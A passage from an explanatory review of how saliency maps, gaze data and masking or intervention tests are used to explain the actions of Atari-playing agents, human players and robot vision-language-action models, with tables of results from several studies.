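The human CTR maps averaged 3.75, which could therefore occur even if more than 90% of the gaze fell outside a sparse mask. The agents' maps averaged 3.25. The difference of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 1.19, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.065. MsPacman had the largest gap. In Space Invaders, the agent's maps scored higher than the human ones, at 3.98 compared with 3.34.

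The score also tends to favour sparser maps that follow gaze. If the nine cells with the most predicted gaze in Seaquest held 15% of it and the top 24 held 30%, a map that followed gaze perfectly would score 7.4 with nine cells and 5.5 with 24. The human maps kept fewer cells than the agents' maps in every game except Enduro, so their higher average may partly reflect their size. But size alone doesn't determine the result, since the human maps for Space Invaders were sparser and still scored lower.

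The comparison with the central blob, which averaged 2.92, avoids this problem because the blob had as many cells as the human map. The human maps did better than the blob in every game except Enduro, where players mostly look towards the middle of the screen. Their average advantage was 0.83, with an interval from −1.08 to 2.73. Most of that advantage came from Freeway, and the average over the other five games was about 0.2.

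### Overt and covert attention

Psychologists distinguish overt attention, which is looking at something, from covert attention, which is concentrating on something without looking at it. A driver can watch the road while keeping track of a cyclist at the edge of view. Eye trackers record only overt attention. Krauss and Yairi use "internal attention" for the combination of gaze, covert attention and short-term visual memory, and suggest that the human CTR maps match it well.

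The best example is the player's own car in Enduro, which the CTR map marks and the gaze map leaves out. A driver has to know where that car is, but could keep track of it through peripheral vision or memory. In MsPacman, the CTR map marks a nearby ghost at the edge of the area the player is looking at. In Space Invaders, it marks the shields and favours the aliens directly above the cannon. A sensible player would keep all these objects in mind.

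The Riverraid maps fit this reading less well. The human CTR map marks most moving objects, including scenery that has no effect on the game. Krauss and Yairi suspect that they had too little data for such a varied game, and the scenery is much fainter in maps averaged over several sparsity levels. Copying could also explain why the scenery is marked. The player controls the plane's speed, so how fast the scenery scrolls shows whether the player has been accelerating or braking. The scenery could then help predict the next action without the player thinking about it.

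The same explanation could apply to the car in Enduro, since its position and motion reflect recent steering. Krauss and Yairi accept that their best example could also be a predictive feature that the player did not attend to. They say that none of the study's measurements could distinguish between the two readings.

### Human gaze and agents' maps

Guo and colleagues had earlier compared perturbation maps of agents in six Atari games with predicted human gaze. The correlation between the maps and gaze was already 0.170 when the agents' networks had random weights, and it was 0.320 after training. During training, agreement with gaze rose as the game score rose, and the average correlation between the two was 0.813.

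The rise in agreement with human gaze suggests that agents learn to respond to many of the objects that people watch. But more than half of the final agreement existed before training, probably because random networks respond to bright or high-contrast objects, and people look at those too. Agreement with gaze also doesn't show how an agent uses an object. In a Breakout example from Guo and colleagues, the agent's map marks the ball, as human gaze does, just before the agent misses it, although it could still have reached it.

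In frames just before an agent lost a life, the agents' saliency maps agreed with human gaze less than usual in Montezuma's Revenge, but more than usual in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. Krauss and Yairi cite this work as showing that agents fail more often when their attention diverges from human gaze, but that describes only the Montezuma's Revenge result.

Agreement between an agent's saliency map and human gaze is mainly evidence that the map is plausible. Gaze data show what people find worth looking at, and the agent's network may have learned a different way to play. If the agent relied on a flicker at the screen's edge that people ignore, a faithful map would score badly against gaze. Gaze is more informative for a map of human play, because it comes from the people whose actions the map is meant to explain. But it is still evidence of what they attended to, and only indirect evidence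 of what caused their moves.

Some researchers also use gaze to infer which features caused a player's actions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained clones to predict players' actions while matching their internal activity to the players' gaze. This raised scores by 13% on average on normal frames, and by 27% on frames with the previous action printed on them as a number. The larger gain suggests that gaze helped keep the clones from relying on the number. The researchers' theory assumes that irrelevant features never affect where an expert looks, but they acknowledge that experts do get distracted. They also say that the method isn't designed to deal with copying over time.

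### Changing the game instead of the pixels

The direct way to test whether a feature causes an agent's behavior is to change the feature and see what the agent does. Researchers had seldom done this by 2019. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps of game-playing agents in 11 papers, and only three were backed by further experimental evidence.

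They tested claims of this kind with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Masking or blurring pixels produces pictures that the game could never show, whereas changing the game's internal state and having the game render the frame produces a normal picture with one fact changed. The tests used three kinds of saliency map and agents trained with a single algorithm.

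In Breakout, a well-known claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the saliency maps are bright around a tunnel. If the agent had a general idea of a tunnel, the bright region should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency around the tunnel grew stronger in one direction and weaker in the other. The saliency pattern also didn't follow the tunnel when they moved the ball and paddle too. These results are evidence against the claim about the agent, but not necessarily against the map, which may have correctly shown that the network responds to a tunnel in one place and not in another.

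In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, usually by leading to an earlier death, so the displayed score did influence its actions. But the score's saliency stayed much the same throughout, and changes in saliency were only weakly related to changes in reward, so the saliency map didn't show how the score affected play.

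Atrey and colleagues also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach. Moving enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency. The researchers conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish explanations by themselves.

More recent work combines the two steps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Breakout agents trained with two related algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the bricks' colour destroyed the DQN and QR-DQN agents' performance during training but barely affected the A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so unfamiliar colours alone can't explain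 the collapse. The DQN and QR-DQN agents therefore depended on how the bricks looked, but the test doesn't show whether they used the bricks' positions to aim.

For a Freeway agent, an intervention could create cases that are rare in recordings. The tester would take 100 states in which the chicken is moving and a car blocks the next lane, then remove the car and run the agent's policy again. In a second set, the tester would keep the cars and redraw the earlier frames so that the chicken appears to have been standing still. The action would change in the first set if the agent relies on the cars, and in the second if it repeats its earlier movement. The tester has to alter one thing at a time. Moving the chicken to another lane, for example, would also change which cars matter.

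### Interventions with human players

Testers can also give human players altered games. One of the methods of de Haan and colleagues is to put the expert in a chosen state and ask for an action. They note that this may be impossible with a human driver if the state is dangerous, but Atari games pose no such danger, and the *Atari-HEAD* setup already pauses the game until the player presses a key. A tester could load pairs of saved states that differ by one object and compare the player's moves.

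The main difficulty is that if the tester stops a player in the middle of a crossing and edits the screen, the player still remembers pressing "up". Starting each trial from an unfamiliar saved state avoids this, but it is less like normal play because the player has no plan under way. Each player should also see only one state of each pair, or see the two far apart in time, and the tester needs enough trials to distinguish an effect from ordinary inconsistency.

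Changing only how each game begins is less intrusive. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) control the starting state to work out which features to mask, without asking the expert anything. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a feature that influences the expert. They applied it to two simple control tasks whose states they could describe with separate variables, which is harder with an Atari screen.

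These experiments would require new recordings, since the finished *Atari-HEAD* games can't be altered. If they included eye tracking, they could also test the interpretation that Krauss and Yairi had to leave open. The tester would pick a ghost in MsPacman that the CTR map marks, then start some players from a state with the ghost and others from the same state without it. If players who never looked at the ghost still chose different moves from those who played without it, they must have noticed it without looking, and it must have affected their moves.

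## Letting an agent act on masked input

The accuracy scores in a masking test come from states that the recorded player reached. When a predictor guesses wrong, the next state it receives is still the one that followed the player's action, so the mistake doesn't affect later states. A closed-loop test includes the effect of mistakes on later states by letting an agent act on masked input for whole episodes and measuring its return, the total reward it collects.

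Suppose a predictor matches the player's action in 95% of recorded states. If its errors were independent, it would match 20 actions in a row about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). For an Atari agent that chooses an action every four frames, 20 actions take 1.3 seconds. Real errors are seldom independent. Every stretch of 20 actions would contain an error if exactly every twentieth action were wrong, but almost 95% of stretches would contain none if the errors came in a few long runs.

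### How one error leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as an inequality. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let ε be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

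imitator's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε.

Until its first error, the imitator is in the same states as the expert, so its chance of ever making an error is at most Tε. After that error, it may be in states the expert never visited, and in the worst case each of up to T steps adds 1 to the loss. Multiplying Tε by T gives the extra term.

The inequality holds whether or not the imitator can recover from a mistake. Suppose the imitator drives beside a ditch and has a 0.1% chance of swerving into it at each step. The expert never drove into the ditch, so the recordings contain no examples of getting out, and the imitator stays there. On average it spends about 5 steps of a 100-step drive in the ditch and about 19 steps of a 200-step drive, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the cost. At 95% agreement, T²ε reaches 20 after 20 steps, which is the highest possible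 cost, so the inequality guarantees nothing for longer episodes.

Errors do less harm when they are easy to correct. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows linearly with T if u is fixed. But ε in this bound is the error rate in the states that the imitator itself visits, which a recording of the expert doesn't contain. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects these states by letting the imitator play and asking the expert what to do in each one. A tester could similarly let a trained agent play on masked input and query its original policy on the full state at every step.

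Later papers differ on how often the quadratic growth occurs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method that learns only from recordings can avoid it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that growth is linear if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the imitator uses one set of weights for all time steps and trains with log loss. If each time step needs a separately learned rule, growth is quadratic again. They also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, rescaling rewards to remove the effect of episode length, and found that longer episodes did not increase the imitator's shortfall.

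These results are less reassuring for masked input. The proof assumes that the imitator's network can represent the expert's policy, but a predictor that receives nine cells can't represent a policy that depends on a tenth. People also act inconsistently, and Foster and colleagues show that for such experts quadratic growth is again unavoidable in the worst case, although it can become linear if mistakes are recoverable.

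### Mismatches that cost nothing

An agent can also disagree with the player often and still do just as well. Suppose a ball takes 20 steps to fall, and the paddle is four columns away from where it will land. The player moves the paddle four times and then waits for 16 steps. An agent that waits for 16 steps and then moves four times also catches the ball, though it matches the player on 12 of the 20 steps, or 60%. Another agent matches the player on the first 19 steps, or 95%, but misses the ball because it moves the paddle away on the last step.

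Ross and colleagues' proof contains an exact expression for what mismatches cost. In terms of reward, it is

return lost = Σ average of [ Q(sₜ, original action) − Q(sₜ, masked agent's action) ].

The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and sₜ is the state that the masked agent reaches at step t. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the original policy from then on. A mismatch between two equally good actions adds nothing to the sum, but a mismatch just before the ball lands can add a lot. Accuracy on recorded play counts each of these as one error, and it is measured in the states the original player reached instead of those the masked agent reaches.

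Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, measured how much individual states matter. They ran a trained policy many times and, in randomly chosen states, replaced its action with a default, repeating the previous action. A state ranked highly if games tended to go well when they kept the policy's action there and badly when they replaced it. They then used the policy only in the top-ranked states and the default everywhere else. The table shows the share of steps in which they had to use the policy to recover 90% of its original reward, under their ranking and under a random one.

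| Game | Their ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 54% | 99% |
| Seaquest | 92% | 91% |
| Space Invaders | 93% | 100% |
| Riverraid | 99% | 100% |

In Pong, the default action was good enough in 58% of steps. The policy would often have repeated its previous action anyway, so this doesn't mean that the agent could disagree with its policy 58% of the time. The last three games are also in Krauss and Yairi's study, and there the policy had to be in control almost throughout. Part of the reason may be the way Pouget and colleagues grouped similar screens to limit the number of states. When they grouped Breakout screens by the positions of the ball and paddle instead, the share fell from 54% to 41%.

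How often a state occurred was a poor guide to its importance. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the pole is usually near the centre, but the most important decisions come when it is about to fall. An accuracy score weights states by how often they occur, so a mask could hide the information needed in those few states and barely lower the score.

### Agents trained on masked input

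Besides using recorded play, Krauss and Yairi trained new agents on masked input. All the agents learned with the same improved version of DQN and received a 21-by-21 grid of encoded features. The plain agents received the whole grid. The others received it through the human CTR masks, the TIOA masks or inverted CTR masks, which weaken or hide what the CTR masks keep. The mean activation was 16% for the CTR and TIOA masks, and therefore 84% for the inverted masks.

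For each game and type of agent, Krauss and Yairi trained three agents from different random starts, for 2.5 million steps each. They then let each agent play 50 episodes, with 1% of its actions chosen at random, and calculated

relative score = (agent's score − random play) / (plain agent's score − random play).

A score of 1 means the agent with masked input did as well as the plain agent, and 0 means it did no better than random play. The table gives averages over the six games. The p-values come from one-sided paired tests.

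| Mask | Mean activation | Relative score | CTR lead (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain agent) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 (−0.24 to 0.44) | 0.238 |
| CTR | 16% | 1.10 | | |
| Inverted CTR | 84% | 0.68 | 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81) | 0.018 |
| TIOA | 16% | 0.52 | 0.59 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.0024 |

Krauss and Yairi describe the CTR agents' advantage over the plain agents as minor and not statistically significant. The results also don't establish that the two perform equally, since the interval includes the possibility that the CTR agents' gain over random play is almost a quarter smaller than the plain agents' gain. The CTR agents' relative scores were 0.79 in Enduro, 0.86 in Seaquest, 0.99 in Freeway, 1.10 in Space Invaders, 1.17 in Riverraid and 1.69 in MsPacman. Without MsPacman, the average would be 0.98.

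In some games, which agents score higher also depends on when they are compared. Krauss and Yairi report that in Riverraid, the CTR agents scored below the plain agents during training but above them in the final evaluation. In Enduro, the CTR agents did as well as the plain agents or better during training, but fell to 0.79 afterwards. Agents took far more random actions during training, which could favour one type over another, but with three runs of each type, the reversals could also be due to chance.

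The inverted masks are the most informative comparison, because they left the agents with about five times as much activation as the CTR masks and still led to lower scores in five of the six games. This is good evidence that the choice of features mattered, not just the amount of activation. In Seaquest, the inverted agents learned almost nothing. The exception was Freeway, where the plain, CTR and inverted agents all did about equally well, perhaps because simply moving up scores well there.

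However, the inverted masks may not fully hide the features that the CTR masks mark. Krauss and Yairi describe setting small values to zero only for the CTR masks, so some hidden features could pass through the inverted masks with small weights. The holes in an inverted mask also show where the hidden objects are. Both effects would help the inverted agents, so the scores may understate how much the features marked by the CTR masks matter.

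The TIOA agents did worse than the inverted agents in every game except Seaquest. The missing cannon in Space Invaders and the missing car in Enduro may be part of the reason. But the masks also differed in form, because the TIOA masks were binary and the CTR masks kept a range of weights. Krauss and Yairi note that other ways of giving an agent gaze information might work better.

The experiment included no agents with random masks, so it is unclear how well an agent could learn from an arbitrary 16% of the grid. The human masks passed the 97% rule at lower rates, from 2% to 8%, and the experiment gives no evidence about agents limited to 2%.

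### Learning from features and using them

Because all these agents learned to play with their input masked, the experiment tests whether the features are enough to learn from, which is how Krauss and Yairi word their conclusion. It doesn't test whether any existing player used those features. For example, an agent trained with the ball masked might learn to follow the ball's shadow instead.

Training the agent on masked input also avoids much of the problem of compounding errors. The agent experiences the consequences of its own mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them, whereas an imitator trained on recordings first encounters them when it plays.

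The CTR masks may also pass on more than a selection of features, because a new agent could learn to act on a mask's shape if that shape reveals what a person would do. Krauss and Yairi, however, say that they transfer the feature selection implied by human actions, "rather than the actions themselves". The inverted masks contain the same shape in negative and still led to much lower scores, which suggests that the shape alone was not enough, though it may have been harder to pick out among so many other features.

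### Running a fixed policy on masked input

The missing counterpart is to let a trained policy play episodes on masked input, with its weights unchanged, and compare its return with its return on full input. This extends the frozen-policy test from single states to whole episodes.

The closest existing experiment is in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021), which Krauss and Yairi cite as a model for their inverted masks. Itaya and colleagues built an Atari agent that multiplies its internal features by an attention map before choosing an action. After training, they replaced each map value m with 1 − m and let the same agent play 100 episodes. The table gives average scores for the version with attention only in the part that chooses actions. The last column converts these scores to Krauss and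 Yairi's scale, where the normal agent is at 1 and random play is at 0.

| Game | Normal | Inverted | Random play | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 595.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,833.8 | 268.9 | 247.8 | 0.00 |
| Space Invaders | 19,102.8 | 306.9 | 142.1 | 0.01 |
| Seaquest | 2,784.0 | 158.2 | 82.8 | 0.03 |
| Beamrider | 28,495.3 | 1,554.2 | 356.5 | 0.04 |
| Fishing Derby | 37.5 | −75.7 | −93.1 | 0.13 |

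Inverting the map destroyed the fixed agents' play, while Krauss and Yairi's agents, which trained under inverted masks, still averaged 0.68. The masks and networks differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, but it does show that the two questions can have very different answers.

Itaya and colleagues conclude that the attended regions are useful for getting a high score. But the score would also be expected to collapse if the agent couldn't handle the altered features. Inverting a value of 0.1 gives 0.9, which makes that feature nine times as strong, and the agent was not trained on such input. Without a comparison to a randomly scrambled map, it is hard to say how much of the drop in score came from hiding the attended regions.

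A test that keeps the marked features would be more useful for judging sufficiency. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) train a suitable kind of mask against a frozen policy, much as Zuo and colleagues train VisionMask. A tester could let the frozen policy play on input masked this way and record the return.

Krauss and Yairi's plain agents would also suit this test, because they already take the encoded grid as input. The tester would record a plain agent's games, train a CTR network on them, and let the unchanged agent play with only the top 9, 18, 35 or 71 cells visible. Random masks of the same size would show how much of any loss came from the unfamiliar input. A high return would mean the agent could play well without the hidden cells. It might do so with different actions, so the tester should also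 record how often the agent would have chosen the same action given the full state.

### Token pruning in robot models

Engineers already run a version of this test when they speed up the vision-language-action models that control robots. These models use much of their computing time on image tokens, so token pruning ranks the tokens, often by attention, and drops the lowest-ranked ones while the model runs. Many pruning methods leave the model's weights unchanged, and researchers judge the methods by whether the robot still completes its task.

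In *When and What to Prune?*, Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present SAPrune, a method that reduces 256 image tokens to 32, or 12.5%. They tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. With the model OpenVLA-OFT, pruning lowered the average success rate from 95.4% to 94.5% and made the model run 1.72 times as fast. With the older OpenVLA, success fell from 74.9% to 74.0%. For all three models they tested on LIBERO, success fell most on the long tasks, by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, though the differences are small.

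In *SpecPrune-VLA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) include the random comparison that Krauss and Yairi's experiment lacks. They could remove only 12.5% of tokens at random before performance dropped, but could remove 86% with little loss when they chose the tokens by attention in the middle and deep layers. The attention ranking therefore contained information about which tokens the model needed.

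They also found that heavy pruning mostly caused failures when the robot was touching or placing an object. Much more pruning was possible when the robot was moving its arm to a general area. Their final method keeps more tokens during slow, precise movements. It reached 96.1% success on LIBERO with 43% of the full model's computation, compared with 96.6% success for the full model.

These results are weak evidence about explanations, partly because the removed tokens also influence the movement. SAPrune removes tokens only after the early layers have processed all of them, so the remaining 32 can already contain information from the other 224. In Wang and colleagues' random comparison, the model processed the complete image to produce the attention scores, then ran again on the selected tokens, so the hidden parts of the image influenced which parts stayed visible, as with the CTR network.

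Task success is also a loose criterion, because a robot can take a different path to pick up a cup than it would have taken with the full image and still succeed. Another pruning method in Shi and colleagues' comparison kept 76 tokens and also reached 94.5% with OpenVLA-OFT, so we can't tell from the success rate which selection better reflects how the full model chose its movements.

Pruning methods don't have to follow an explanation's ranking. SAPrune keeps some tokens with lower attention because keeping only the highest-ranked ones can remove nearby objects and landmarks that the robot needs. The robot's success rate therefore reflects the whole selection procedure, not just the attention map. To test the map itself, a researcher would have to remove the low-ranked tokens before the first layer, compare the result with random selections of the same size, and check whether the robot still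 makes the same movements.
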